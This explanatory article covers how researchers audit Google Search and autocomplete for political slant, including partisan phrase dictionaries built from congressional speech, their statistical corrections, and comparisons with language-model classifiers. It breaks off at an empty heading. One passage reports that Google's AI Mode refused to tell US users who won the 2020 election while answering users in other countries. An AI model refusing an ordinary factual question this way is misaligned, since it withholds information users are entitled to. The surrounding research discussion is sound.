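# Measuring political slant in Google Search and autocomplete: partisan phrase dictionaries and what audits have found

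## Results pages, autocomplete and the meanings of political slant

When a user enters a query, Google Search returns a page of links to websites, short summaries of them, news stories and other material. Political slant in a search engine means a lean toward one party or ideology, either on that results page or in the queries Google suggests while the user is still typing. Researchers, journalists and advocacy groups have been trying to measure it for about a decade, mostly in the United States, and they disagree about what they have found. Some of the disagreement is about Google, but a good part of it arises because people use the word "slant" for several different measurements.

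The best-known American complaints come from the right. In 2018 President Trump accused Google of showing only negative news about him. In December 2026, *247-to-29 Imbalance* (Ruiz, 2026) reported a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative media watchdog. Its staff searched Google's News tab for the names of 100 current and former members of Congress. They got 247 stories from outlets that AllSides, a media-rating company, places on the left, and 29 from outlets it places on the right. In *Automatically generating and ranking results*, Google writes, "Political leanings do not influence how Google ranks search results", and cites studies by Stanford and The Economist as finding no political bias.

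Google and the critics who think it leans left agree that it matters whether search results are slanted. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) summarises research finding that most users believe search rankings are unbiased and that the top three results take more than half of all clicks. In laboratory experiments, biased rankings have also shifted the preferences of undecided voters. The critics therefore see Google's rankings as a quiet influence on elections. Google argues in *Search ranking is based on many things, British politics isn’t one* that distorted results would damage users' trust and its business.

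### What is on a results page

The basic unit of a results page is what Google calls a text result. It has an attribution (the site's name and address), a title that links to the page, and a snippet of one to three lines that summarises the page. Google's systems produce the snippet automatically, mostly by taking the publisher's own text from the page, but sometimes by using a description that the site's owner wrote for the purpose. They choose the passage that best fits the search, so one article can appear with different snippets under different queries, as Google's *Control your snippets in search results* explains.

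Google shows its text results alongside boxes of news stories, images, videos, a list of related searches, and a "People also ask" box of questions that open to show short answers. Robertson and colleagues collected results for political queries in the weeks after Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and identified 14 types of result, including embedded tweets and "knowledge" boxes meant to answer the query directly. Pages held between 7 and 25 elements, with an average of about 15, counting each card in a news box separately. Knowledge boxes and news cards were prominent at the top. Google has since added AI-written answers above the links for some queries.

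A claim that "Google's results lean left" should specify which part of the results page it means. The news box could lean one way and the ordinary links below it the other, and anyone who counts only links will miss any slant in the text of the snippets.

### How autocomplete differs from ranking

To rank pages, Google's systems work out what the query means, then weigh how relevant, reputable and usable each page is, along with the searcher's location and settings. One sign of quality is whether other prominent websites link to the page. Google says it did not design these systems to analyse a page's viewpoint or political leaning.

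Autocomplete chooses which queries to suggest. Google says its suggestions reflect other people's real searches, adjusted for language, location, current interest and the user's own past searches, and that some come from word patterns across the web. Because suggestions draw on what the public types, a slanted suggestion may simply be a popular search.

However, Google also removes suggestions that readers could interpret as a position for or against a political figure or party, or as a claim about the integrity of an election. Automated filters catch most of these, and staff remove others by hand. To apply this rule, Google's staff or systems must judge whether a phrase takes a side, which Google says its ranking systems do not do. A missing suggestion is therefore hard to interpret, because few people may have searched for it or a filter may have blocked it. Google Trends, a public tool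 that shows how popular a search is, cannot establish which explanation is right, since autocomplete, according to Google, does more than list the most common queries.

### Looking in from outside

Google does not publish its ranking code, so outsiders study the search engine's output. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, define an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying a system and observing its output to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and its effects. These conclusions hold only in aggregate, so a single odd results page proves very little.

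The audit method comes from research on discrimination. In the 1970s economists at the US housing department sent out testers to see whether landlords and agents treated people of different races alike. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed testing internet platforms in the same way. Its opening example is SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system, which was a kind of search engine. The airline's employees noticed that travel agents tended to pick the first flight listed, so they arranged the display to favour American's own flights. The airline's president told Congress that favouring those flights was the reason for building the system. In 1984 regulators ordered the company to disclose its sorting criteria.

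Disclosure would probably achieve less with Google. Sandvig and colleagues point out that a complex algorithm's behaviour depends on the data it processes, so nobody will find an explicit instruction to discriminate in the code. Political audits of search engines mostly use two of the five audit designs they describe, which range from reading the code to paying many people to run searches.

**Automated queries from clean browsers.** Researchers write scripts that open the search page, type a query, scroll down and save the results. *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025), an audit of Google and Bing before the 2024 US election, describes the advantages of this method. The scripts can search at fixed times, so that breaking news does not distort comparisons, and from chosen internet addresses, which controls for location. Running many scripts at once averages out random variation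 in search results. In *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025), an audit before the 2023 Swiss federal elections, each script cleared its cookies and closed the browser after every query to reduce the effect of earlier searches on later ones.

This design works well for showing what Google returns to a user with no search history, and whether results differ between two queries or two places. It doesn't show what people with years of search history see. It also doesn't show what they would have typed, because the researchers choose the queries. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* that bare candidate or party names, a common choice in audits, are not how people usually search and can skew the results.

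A user's location can also greatly affect the results. In *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, Molloy (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google's built-in chatbot declined to tell users in the United States who had won that election. Reporters who routed their connections through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada received a direct answer, so an audit run only from France would have missed the refusal. Google called the refusal a technical gap, but nobody outside the company could verify that explanation.

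**Pages from real users.** Some audits ask volunteers to install a browser extension that saves the results pages they receive. Robertson and colleagues recruited 187 people, and the extension ran each search twice at the same moment, once in the person's normal window, with their logins and history, and once in an incognito window without their cookies. Any difference between the two pages beyond random noise is personalisation, meaning that Google has adjusted the results to the individual, which an audit using only a clean browser cannot detect.

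The sample of volunteers is the weak point. Half of the 187 leaned liberal, and only 22% viewed Trump positively, at a time when his approval rating averaged about 42%. The searches also began from 21 queries that the researchers had chosen, plus Google's own suggestions. Other researchers let the extension record people's everyday searches, which is more realistic but makes it harder to identify causes. If conservatives see more conservative sites, Google may have tailored the page, or they may have searched for different things. Neither design can show why Google's systems produced a page or whether anyone intended the result.

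### Four things "slant" can mean

Suppose an auditor has a pile of saved pages. There are at least four ways to decide which way they lean.

- **The wording of the text.** Does the title, snippet or article use one side's language? Researchers can count partisan phrases such as "death tax", the Republican name for the estate tax, or pay people to read and label the text.
- **The politics of the source.** Where do raters place the outlet as a whole? The Media Research Center's count works this way, and it scores every story from an outlet alike, whatever the story says.
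- **The politics of the audience.** Who reads the site or shares its links? If mostly Republicans share a site's articles on Facebook, the site counts as right-leaning.
- **The parties or issues mentioned.** How often do results name each party, or the topics that its voters care about most? Damião and colleagues use this measure, on the view that visibility is itself an advantage.

Each has an obvious failing. A left-leaning paper can run a conservative column, a site's readers may not share its editors' politics, and a party can get heavy coverage because of a scandal. Even reading the articles takes care. In *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2022) paid workers to label news results on 57 controversial topics as for or against. They then had to convert the labels to liberal or conservative topic by topic, because support for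 legal abortion counts as liberal but support for the Cuba embargo counts as conservative.

The four measures can disagree about a single page. Imagine that a user searches for "estate tax" on the day Republicans introduce a bill to abolish it, and gets these four invented results:

| Result | Partisan phrase in snippet | Raters' view of source | Audience | Party named in title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
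| National newspaper | "death tax" (right) | Left | Mostly left | Democrats |
| Local TV station | "death tax" (right) | Left | Mostly right | Democrats |
| Opinion magazine | None | Left | Mostly left | Democrats |
| Business daily | "death tax" (right) | Centre | Mostly right | Republicans |

Auditors could correctly reach three different verdicts on this page, depending on which of four measures they used. The page leans right by wording, since three snippets use a Republican phrase and none uses a Democratic one. It leans left by source and is even by audience. It favours the Democrats three to one by mentions, though the titles may well be critical of them.

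### Amplification needs a baseline

A results page can lean politically without Google having caused the lean. Gezici and colleagues point out that a page may be skewed because the collection of documents is skewed, even if the ranking adds nothing. To say that Google amplifies one side is to say that its output is more partisan than some baseline.

If each link to a left-leaning outlet scores −1 and each link to a right-leaning outlet scores +1, a results page with six left links and four right links averages −0.2. Compared with an even split, which would average 0, the page amplifies the left. But if 60% of the available news stories on the subject came from left-leaning outlets and the rest from right-leaning ones, the supply would also average −0.2, and compared with that supply the page would amplify neither side. If the supply were 70% left-leaning, it would average −0.4, and Google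 would be softening the lean.

Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, turned this into a formula for Twitter's search function. Input bias is the average score of everything that matches the query. Output bias is the score of the ranked list, with more weight on the top. Ranking bias is the difference:

ranking bias = output bias − input bias

To measure output bias, they average the scores for the top result alone, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and take the mean of those averages. The order of the links can then matter more than how many lean each way. With three left links and two right ones, the input bias is −0.2 on the scoring above, but the output bias is about +0.43 if the two right links come first and −0.74 if they come last.

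Kulshrestha and colleagues found that tweets matching 25 political queries in December 2015 leaned Democratic on average, and that Twitter's ranking shifted this lean and sometimes reversed it. Bandy's review of algorithm audits, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), describes a 2018 audit that found a similar effect on Google, where the news items leaned slightly left but the ranking moved the average page slightly right.

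The Twitter researchers could collect the matching tweets, but nobody outside Google has a list of every page it could have shown. Auditors need a substitute for that list, and the choice is partly political. Damião and colleagues ask whether parties should get equal attention, or attention in proportion to past votes, polls or media coverage. Gezici and colleagues chose an even split between opposing views, partly because many of their questions have no scientific answer and partly because labelling everything available would have cost too much. They also hold that a one-sided page is a problem for the reader whatever its cause. That is a reasonable criticism of Google for failing to correct slant, but it doesn't establish whether Google added any.

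After the conservative site PJ Media published a study of Google's results in 2018, Techdirt's *Actual Research On Political Bias In Search Results Would Be Useful* (2018) reported an analysis of the sites PJ Media had listed. The left-wing sites published far more and attracted more links from other sites. Publishing volume is a reasonable proxy for supply, but links are a more problematic one because Google uses them to rank results. They help explain why a results page is lopsided without showing that it is fair.

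The same test applies to the Media Research Center's figures. Of the 276 stories from outlets with a left or right rating, 89% came from left-rated outlets. Google's ranking added no slant only if about 89% of the comparable stories available about those lawmakers also came from left-rated outlets. That may be the case, since Damião and colleagues note that AllSides-style ratings put many widely trusted American outlets on the left. Only a count of the available stories could settle the question.

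## A dictionary of partisan phrases built from politicians' speech

To score the wording of a single article or snippet, rather than the outlet that published it, researchers need to know which phrases are typical of each side. The speech of American politicians is a convenient source, because their party is public and Congress publishes almost everything they say in debate. Economists first used this record to measure newspaper slant, and a team studying Google borrowed the idea nine years later.

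### Newspapers that talk like members of Congress

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, illustrate the method with the federal tax on the property of people who have died. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A senior Republican staffer described training members to say "death tax" because "estate tax" sounds like a tax on the wealthy and "death tax" sounds like a tax on everyone. Newspapers differed in the same way. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative Washington Times used it 1.3 times as often.

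To find such phrases, Gentzkow and Shapiro ran a script over the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of Congress, that removed very common words, cut the rest down to their roots and counted every two-word and three-word phrase by speaker. Congress uses millions of phrases, many of them procedural, such as "yield the remainder of my time", so they kept only those that newspapers used moderately often. A two-word phrase, for example, had to appear in between 200 and 15,000 newspaper headlines over six years. They then ranked the remaining phrases by Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which grows with the gap between the parties' rates of use and with the amount of evidence for that gap, and kept the top 500 of each length.

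Many of the phrases match known party strategy. In a 2005 memo on President Bush's Social Security plan, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates to say "personal accounts" and never "private accounts". The script did not use the memo, but "personal accounts" ranked among the most Republican phrases in Congress and "private accounts" among the most Democratic. The list also includes "Rosa Parks" on the Democratic side and "Grand Ole Opry" on the Republican side, which probably reflect tributes more than arguments.

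The next step ties each phrase to ideology, which Gentzkow and Shapiro measured by Bush's share of the 2004 two-party vote in the member's district or state. For every phrase p they fitted a straight line across all members:

share of p in a member's speech = a + b × Bush's vote share

The share is out of all the member's uses of the 1,000 listed phrases. If b is positive, the phrase becomes more common as constituencies become more Republican. They then asked which vote share would best fit the phrases in a given newspaper:

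slant = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

Here f is the phrase's share in the newspaper, and the sums run over all 1,000 phrases. In an invented example with two phrases, members from places where nobody voted for Bush never say "death tax", while members from places where everybody did use it for 2% of their listed phrases. The pattern for "estate tax" is reversed. For "death tax", a is 0 and b is 0.02; for "estate tax", a is 0.02 and b is −0.02. A paper with 0.8% "death tax" and 1.2% "estate tax" scores 0.00032 / 0.0008 = 0.4, so its phrasing matches that of a member from a constituency where Bush won 40% of the vote. The index ranks newspapers against one another. Gentzkow and Shapiro did not offer it as a measure of distance from unbiased reporting.

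Gentzkow and Shapiro scored 433 daily newspapers with 74% of the country's daily circulation. They left out opinion pieces and Associated Press stories as far as the databases allowed. Papers in Republican areas used more Republican language, and local voting explained about a fifth of the variation in slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro also checked whether the papers had made their readers Republican. They used local church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which predicts how an area votes but is unlikely to have been affected by newspaper slant, and the relationship between local politics and slant held.

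Owners mattered much less. Papers with the same owner tended to have similar slant, but mostly because owners buy papers in politically and geographically similar places. When Gentzkow and Shapiro adjusted for state and local voting, ownership explained about 4% of the variation in slant, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Executives' political donations did not predict slant either. They concluded that newspapers mostly use the language their readers want. This matters for search because much of the text Google draws on already leans left or right for commercial reasons.

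The index is noisy. Among members of Congress, its scores correlated at 0.61 with actual ideology, so only 37% of the variation in scores was real and 63% was noise. If newspapers' scores are equally noisy, readers' politics explain around half of the real variation. The index also correlated at 0.40 with readers' ratings of newspapers on Mondo Times, a media directory, although most papers had only a few ratings, and those covered opinion pages as well as news.

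Phrase counts can confuse a newspaper's subject matter with its politics. The Chicago Defender, a Black newspaper, scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average, so Gentzkow and Shapiro dropped it. A large share of its hits came from the phrase "African American", which strongly predicts a liberal speaker in Congress but in the Defender mostly reflected whom the paper covered. The same error can arise on any search results page about a topic that one party discusses more than the other.

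### The simpler score used for search

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets*, needed a dictionary for two jobs: choosing political queries to send to Google, and scoring the text that came back. They credit Gentzkow and Shapiro with the method but replaced the regressions with a single ratio, the cue score:

γ = (PrR − PrD) / (PrR + PrD)

PrR is the phrase's frequency in Republican text (its uses divided by the total amount of text), and PrD is its frequency in Democratic text. If Republicans use a phrase 9 times per 100,000 words and Democrats use it once, γ is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. A phrase that both parties use equally often scores 0, and one that only Democrats use scores −1.

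If a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to belong to either party, and then hears a phrase with score γ once, the probability that the speaker is a Republican becomes (1 + γ) / 2. A score of 0.8 gives a probability of 90%. Assuming the two parties spoke the same amount, "death tax" would score about 0.83 and "estate tax" about −0.62 on the 2005 counts from Congress.

This simple ratio counts every Republican the same, whether from a marginal seat or a safe one, whereas the newspaper index distinguished between them. It also doesn't account for how common a phrase is. A split of 900 uses to 100 gives the same 0.8 as 9 to 1, although the larger counts are far stronger evidence that the phrase is partisan.

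Hu and colleagues collected speeches and letters by 20 Democrats and 19 Republicans from Vote Smart, a website that catalogues information about politicians. They included Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton and all the congressional leaders, because leaders publish a lot and tend to set their party's agenda. They kept documents from January 2008 to August 2018, because older ones had filled the dictionary with issues that no longer mattered in 2018. Within each year, they discarded documents at random until both parties had the same number, so that differences in how much the parties published would not skew the scores. They then scored all single words and two-word phrases and dropped any with fewer than 50 uses, which left 69,901 terms (13,464 words and 56,437 phrases).

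| Term | γ | Republican share of uses, if both sides wrote equally much |
|---|---|---|
| LGBT | −0.92 | 4% |
| climate crisis | −0.91 | 4.5% |
| equal pay | −0.90 | 5% |
| gun safety | −0.85 | 7.5% |
| burdensome regulation | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| illegal immigrant | 0.86 | 93% |
| bureaucrat | 0.89 | 94.5% |
| Obamacare | 0.91 | 95.5% |
| death tax | 0.98 | 99% |

Near the ends of the scale, small differences in γ correspond to large differences in use. "Death tax" scores 0.98, which means 99 Republican uses for each Democratic one, while "Obamacare" scores 0.91, which means about 21. Most of the dictionary scores far from either end. The average is −0.03 for single words and 0.01 for phrases, so the list as a whole leans neither way.

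The table also mixes two kinds of term. "Death tax" and "gun safety" are one side's names for things both sides talk about. "LGBT" is closer to a plain description of a subject that Democrats raise more often. A conservative article opposing LGBT rights would therefore get a left-leaning score each time it used the term, which is the same problem as with the Chicago Defender.

### Why rare phrases look partisan by chance

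A phrase that appears only once in the whole collection must score 1 or −1, because only one party used it. With more uses, chance still affects the score, but by less. If neither party favours a phrase and both wrote the same amount, each use is like a coin toss between them, and the score γ has a standard deviation of 1/√n after n uses. That is about 0.32 after 10 uses, 0.14 after 50 and 0.05 after 400.

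Hu and colleagues set the cut-off at 50 uses because people would be unlikely to recognise rarer terms as partisan, but it also seems high enough to keep chance from producing many partisan scores. For a term with 50 uses and no real lean, chance alone pushes the score beyond 0.5 in either direction about three times in 10,000. Even if all 69,901 terms were like this, only around 21 would score beyond 0.5 in either direction.

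But politicians repeat themselves, so the uses are not independent. If five politicians used a phrase ten times each, the 50 uses would amount to only five coin tosses, one for each politician's party. The standard deviation rises to 0.45. One time in 16, all five will belong to the same party and the phrase will score exactly 1 or −1. With only 39 politicians in the collection, this could easily happen. The Vote Smart dictionary gives "defend proud" and "spend percentage" a score of 1, and those scores seem more likely to come from a few offices' stock phrases than from Republican strategy.

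A higher cut-off does not solve the problem either, as Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed in *Fightin' Words* with Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000. One of the scores they tested, from a method called WordScores, is γ with the sign reversed. It gives its most extreme values to words that only one party used, which in these speeches included "bankruptcy" for the Democrats and "Chinese" for the Republicans. "Bankruptcy" was relevant, because a Democratic senator wanted to stop clinic protesters from escaping fines by declaring bankruptcy, but it is an odd choice for the word that best defines the dispute. If researchers require more uses, words that barely pass the new threshold fill the top of the list. Monroe and colleagues found the same flaw in a list in the book *Freakonomics* of the baby names that best signal educated parents. Names needed ten appearances to qualify,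 and the top names had probably appeared little more than ten times.

### Two corrections

The remedy in *Fightin' Words* is to judge each word by how sure the evidence makes us, as well as by how lopsided its use is. Let yR and yD be the two parties' uses of a word, and nR and nD their total words. Monroe and colleagues add α imaginary uses to each party's count, where α is larger for words that are common in Senate speech generally, and α0 is the total of all these additions. They then compare the odds of each party using the word:

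δ = log[(yR + α) / (nR + α0 − yR − α)] − log[(yD + α) / (nD + α0 − yD − α)]

The imaginary uses are the same for both parties, so they pull δ towards zero. The pull is strong when real uses are few and negligible when there are thousands. Dividing δ by its approximate standard deviation gives a z-score:

z = δ / √[1/(yR + α) + 1/(yD + α)]

If the parties spoke the same amount, a phrase with 9 Republican uses and 1 Democratic use has the same γ, 0.8, as a phrase with 900 and 100. Without the imaginary uses, the z-score is about 2.1 for the rarer phrase and about 21 for the more common one. A few coincidences could produce the first score, but not the second.

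On the abortion speeches, this method ranked obscure words lower and words that a reader would expect higher. Republicans talked about the baby and the details of the procedure, and Democrats about women and their right to choose. Monroe and colleagues also tried a stricter version that sets a word's score to zero unless there is strong evidence of a difference between the parties. They checked it on speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where nobody would expect partisan language. It found only a handful of words with very slight leanings, including "football", which was marginally Republican.

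But a z-score is a poor replacement for γ in a dictionary, because a very common word with a slight lean can have a higher z-score than a rare slogan that only one party uses. It works better for choosing which phrases to include, with γ or a smoothed version of it used to measure how partisan they are. Gentzkow and Shapiro had in effect already chosen phrases this way, since ranking by chi-squared selects nearly the same words as ranking by z-scores. Hu and colleagues did not, and relied on the count of 50.

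The other correction came from two of the economists behind the newspaper index and a colleague at Amazon. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) examines whether the parties' language had grown further apart since 1873. It covers 508,352 different phrases, used 287 million times in total. It measures how confidently a listener could identify a speaker's party from a single phrase, using the same probability, (1 + γ) / 2, as above.

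The obvious way to measure partisanship uses the same speeches twice, first to learn which phrases are Republican and then to test how well those phrases identify Republicans. If one Republican senator often repeats a phrase, the phrase looks Republican and then correctly identifies that senator. When Gentzkow and colleagues assigned parties to speakers at random, which removed any real difference between the parties, this method still found a lot of partisanship. A significant bias remained even after they dropped the rarest 99% of phrases, with a cut-off of between 40 and 192 uses in a session of Congress. The Vote Smart cut-off of 50 uses is near the bottom of that range, and it counts uses over a decade rather than a single session.

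They fixed the problem in two ways. A "leave-out" calculation scores each speaker using only what everyone else said, so a speaker's own favorite phrases no longer count. Their preferred method fits a statistical model that penalizes every difference between the parties, so small or poorly supported differences shrink to zero. The model also adjusts for speakers' home state, region and gender, among other things, because southerners may share phrases for reasons unrelated to party.

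With the correction, a listener who heard one minute of a speech in 1873–75 had a 54% chance of guessing the speaker's party, compared with 50% by random guessing. The figure was 57% in 1989–90 and 73% by 2007–09. Without the correction, language appears to have been at least as partisan in the nineteenth century as it is today. The rise to 73% began with the 1994 election, when Newt Gingrich's Republicans took Congress with help from consultants who tested phrases on the public. Gentzkow and colleagues think this kind of persuasion probably caused the rise, but they do not claim to have proved it.

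Most of the growth came from the parties using different words for the same topic rather than choosing different topics. This helps anyone building a dictionary, because there are now far more phrases like "death tax" to find. But even a full minute of a politician's speech, about 33 phrases after cleaning, leads to a wrong guess about the speaker's party more than a quarter of the time. A search snippet is much shorter and usually comes from a journalist, so the score of a single snippet is almost worthless as evidence, and an audit has to average over thousands of them. Averaging reduces chance errors, which should fall on both sides about equally, but it doesn't correct errors from phrases like "African American" that indicate a subject rather than a slant.

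### Dictionaries, classifiers and language models

Counting phrases is an old technique, and researchers now have alternatives. One is an ideology classifier, a model that labels a whole text as left or right. Some classifiers learn from labelled texts, while "zero-shot" classifiers receive only the names of the labels. Researchers can also ask a large language model to judge the text. *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (Golub and Padó, 2026) describes the same progression from word frequencies to language models in research on party positions.

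Recent comparisons with other methods have been unfavorable to these dictionaries. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) took the 1,000 most partisan two-word phrases from congressional speeches of 2015–16, keeping only phrases that also occurred in its news transcripts, and compared this method with annotation by a language model. It found that patterns learned from Congress did not carry over well to television news. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scored Reddit comments with phrases from the 2021 Congressional Record and compared the results with those of seven classifiers. The scores agreed with all seven more often than expected by chance, but only modestly.

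The Reddit comparison cannot show which method was wrong, because the classifiers also make mistakes. Both tests also applied phrases from Congress to very different kinds of language, broadcast talk and online argument. Snippets from news articles and politicians' websites are probably closer to congressional speech, so a dictionary may do better on them, but that would need to be tested.

The best argument for using a language model instead of a dictionary is that it takes the whole sentence into account. Consider "Economists say the so-called death tax affects almost nobody." The only partisan phrase in it is "death tax", so a dictionary scores the sentence 0.98, nearly as Republican as text can get, although it undercuts the Republican argument. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores negation and sarcasm. Quotation causes a similar problem. When Gentzkow and Shapiro checked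 newspaper articles containing seven of their phrases, about 10% of the hits were in quotation marks, but for "death tax", the most famous partisan phrase in the dictionary, it was 36%. A dictionary can still be fairly defended as a measure of exposure to one side's vocabulary, since a person skimming a results page sees the words "death tax" either way, but its score should not be described as the article's opinion.

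A dictionary has the advantage that anyone can check its scores. If a page scores 0.6, a sceptic can list the phrases responsible, look up how often each party used them and dispute any that seem misplaced. A language model can generate reasons for its rating, but those reasons may not be what produced it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) used two language models to label documents as left, neutral or right. The prompt told the models to consider policy positions and choice of issues, and to look for partisan terms, with "death tax" and "pro-life" as right-leaning examples and "estate tax" and "pro-choice" as left-leaning ones. The prompt therefore contained a small dictionary, but readers of the results cannot tell how much weight those terms received.

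Checking is especially important because some users of classifiers do so little of it. Chen (2025), in *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse*, measured the politics of chatbots with an off-the-shelf classifier after testing it on twelve paragraphs, each a model example of one ideology. The classifier passed easily, but real news text is seldom so clear-cut, so the test provides little evidence of how it handles ordinary writing.

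Critics of Google may also trust a dictionary more than a language model, because the dictionary's scores come from what Republicans and Democrats said. Chen cites a Stanford study in which more than 10,000 Americans from both parties rated the answers of 24 language models and saw all of them as leaning liberal. A conservative who suspects technology companies of bias has little reason to accept slant scores from one of their models.

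Dictionaries have less of an advantage over language models in repeatability and speed than they once did. A dictionary gives the same text the same score every time, on any laptop. A company can change or withdraw a language model that it hosts, which makes an old audit impossible to repeat. Researchers can avoid this by using models whose weights are public, such as the versions of Qwen and Gemma used in the document-labelling study, and by saving the exact version and settings. Labelling in that study took about 24 hours per 100,000 documents on a single large graphics processor, so a million would take about ten days. This is slower than counting phrases but feasible for a university. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) cites work in which language models' estimates of politicians' ideology were stable and as good as those of older text-scaling methods, though it also lists replicability among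 the open questions.

Dictionaries go out of date quickly. One that ends in August 2018 contains nothing from the pandemic or from either of the presidential terms that have begun since. Old phrases can also change sides. In Gentzkow and colleagues' lists, "minimum wage" was among the most Republican phrases of 1987–88, and it later became strongly Democratic. "American people" leaned slightly Democratic in 2007–08 and Republican in 2015–16. Monroe and colleagues found that in debates on judges, the word "vote" was more typical of whichever party held the White House, since that party wanted its nominees confirmed. Rebuilding the dictionary for each audit solves this and takes little work. The Reddit study did so by matching 2021 comments with 2021 speeches. Language models also have a cut-off date, but they cover much more of the vocabulary from before it.

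Outside the United States, γ has a more basic limitation, because it needs exactly two sides. WordScores, an older method with the same formula, can handle more. Researchers give each party a position, then average the positions, weighting each by how often that party uses a phrase. With three parties at −1, 0.2 and 1, and 2, 3 and 5 uses per 100,000 words, the score is (−2 + 0.6 + 5) / 10 = 0.36. But researchers have to choose the positions, and one line from left to right may not suit a country where parties also divide over region, religion or Europe. Small collections of text also produce odd results outside the United States. Monroe and colleagues found examples in published studies, including "motorway" as a Labour word in Britain and "pornography" as the word that best defined the German left.

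Researchers can use language models without such a list of phrases, and have already applied them to speeches in European parliaments, as in *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025). But *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) reports that the models can order parties from left to right but can't place them accurately on a scale. This is a serious limitation for an audit of amplification, because the auditor needs to know how much more partisan a snippet is than the page it came from.

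A dictionary is still a sensible first tool for measuring slant in a very large number of short texts in a two-party country, particularly when the audience for the results is suspicious. A language model is better for judging what an article argues, provided that people have labelled a sample of the same kind of text to check it against. Auditors can also combine the two by counting phrases in all the texts and then having people or a model read a sample of the hits in context. Gentzkow and Shapiro did this by hand in 2010 for seven phrases. They found that about 71% of the hits came from the newspapers' own news stories, as intended, but that roughly half of the hits for "death tax" came from opinion pieces that the search should have excluded.

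## Searching with left-leaning and right-leaning queries

Most early audits of political search used neutral queries, such as a candidate's name. But a voter who resents the "death tax" and one who wants to keep the "estate tax" type different words, and Google tries to match its results to those words. To find out whether these voters end up reading different things, researchers have taken partisan queries from politicians' speeches, search companies' records and partisans themselves.

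### Queries from a dictionary

Hu and colleagues began with the dictionary they had built from politicians' speeches and letters. Two Americans who knew US politics well read every two-word phrase with a cue score beyond 0.5 in either direction and picked the ones that would work as searches. They rejected phrases such as "defend proud", which were unlikely to bring up news or political pages. They also filled in missing words, so that "sanctity life" became "sanctity of life" and "operation choke" became "operation choke point". Since these choices are subjective, Hu and colleagues accepted everything the two readers proposed, then discarded queries at random until the two sides balanced. That left 1,050 queries, including these:

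| Topic | Left-leaning query | Right-leaning query |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | gun violence | gun rights |
| Taxes | tax giveaway | repeal death tax |
| Pregnancy | access contraception | elective abortion |
| Health programmes | cut Medicaid | raid Medicare |

Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning queries partly means comparing different subjects. The two queries in a pair share a topic, but people who type them are rarely looking for the same information. A good result for "gun violence" might be a page of statistics on shootings, while a good result for "gun rights" might be a page about the Second Amendment. Hu and colleagues analysed 24 topics, and six of them, including LGBT issues, had no pairs because their queries came from only one side.

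The researchers also added the names of 3,520 politicians and classified each as left or right by party. This brought the total to 4,570 root queries, the ones they chose themselves.

### Queries from search logs

A search company can use clicks instead of politicians' speeches to measure the political slant of queries. In *Political Insights*, Borra and Weber (2012) took anonymised Yahoo searches that had ended in a click on an American political blog and scored each query by the politics of the blogs it led to. Price (2011), in *A New Tool From Yahoo Labs*, describes searches by hundreds of thousands of people between May 2010 and January 2011, leading to 155 prominent blogs. As a check, Borra and Weber compared the searchers' zip codes with election results and found that the politics of the blogs people read matched their neighbourhoods' votes fairly well.

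A companion paper by Weber, Garimella and Borra (2012), *Mining Web Query Logs to Analyze Political Issues*, extended the list to 1,099 blogs and gives the formula:

leaning = (vL/VL + s) / (vL/VL + vR/VR + 2s)

Here vL is the number of clicks from the query to left-leaning blogs, and VL is the total from all queries to those blogs. vR and VR are the same counts for right-leaning blogs. The small constant s keeps a query with a single click from getting an extreme score. The score runs from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Apart from s, this is the cue score γ on a different scale, with clicks in place of words. A leaning of 0.01 corresponds to a γ of 0.98, the score of "death tax" in the Vote Smart dictionary.

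"Is obama the worst president ever" scored 0.01 and "obama accomplishments" scored 0.86. "Is obamacare constitutional" scored 0.16, while "is affordable care act unconstitutional" scored 0.78, although both queries concern the same legal question. The name people used for the law correlated with the kind of blog they chose to read, which suggests that people use at least some of the politicians' vocabulary when they search.

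Queries about Democratic politicians, however, had an average leaning of 0.44, to the right of queries about Republican politicians, at 0.54. Weber and colleagues concluded that each side likes to discuss the other side's politicians. The average for all queries was 0.59, so queries about Republicans leaned left only in comparison with queries about Democrats. A name's leaning could also change quickly. "Joe biden" went from 0.12 in the summer of 2011 to 0.98 in the autumn, though most queries kept a similar score. This is a problem for classifying politicians' names by party, as Hu and colleagues did, because a person who searches for a Republican senator may well be a Democrat looking for a scandal.

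The method hasn't become standard, probably because search companies rarely share their logs with outsiders. It also covers only people who click on political blogs, which most voters don't do.

### Asking partisans what they would type

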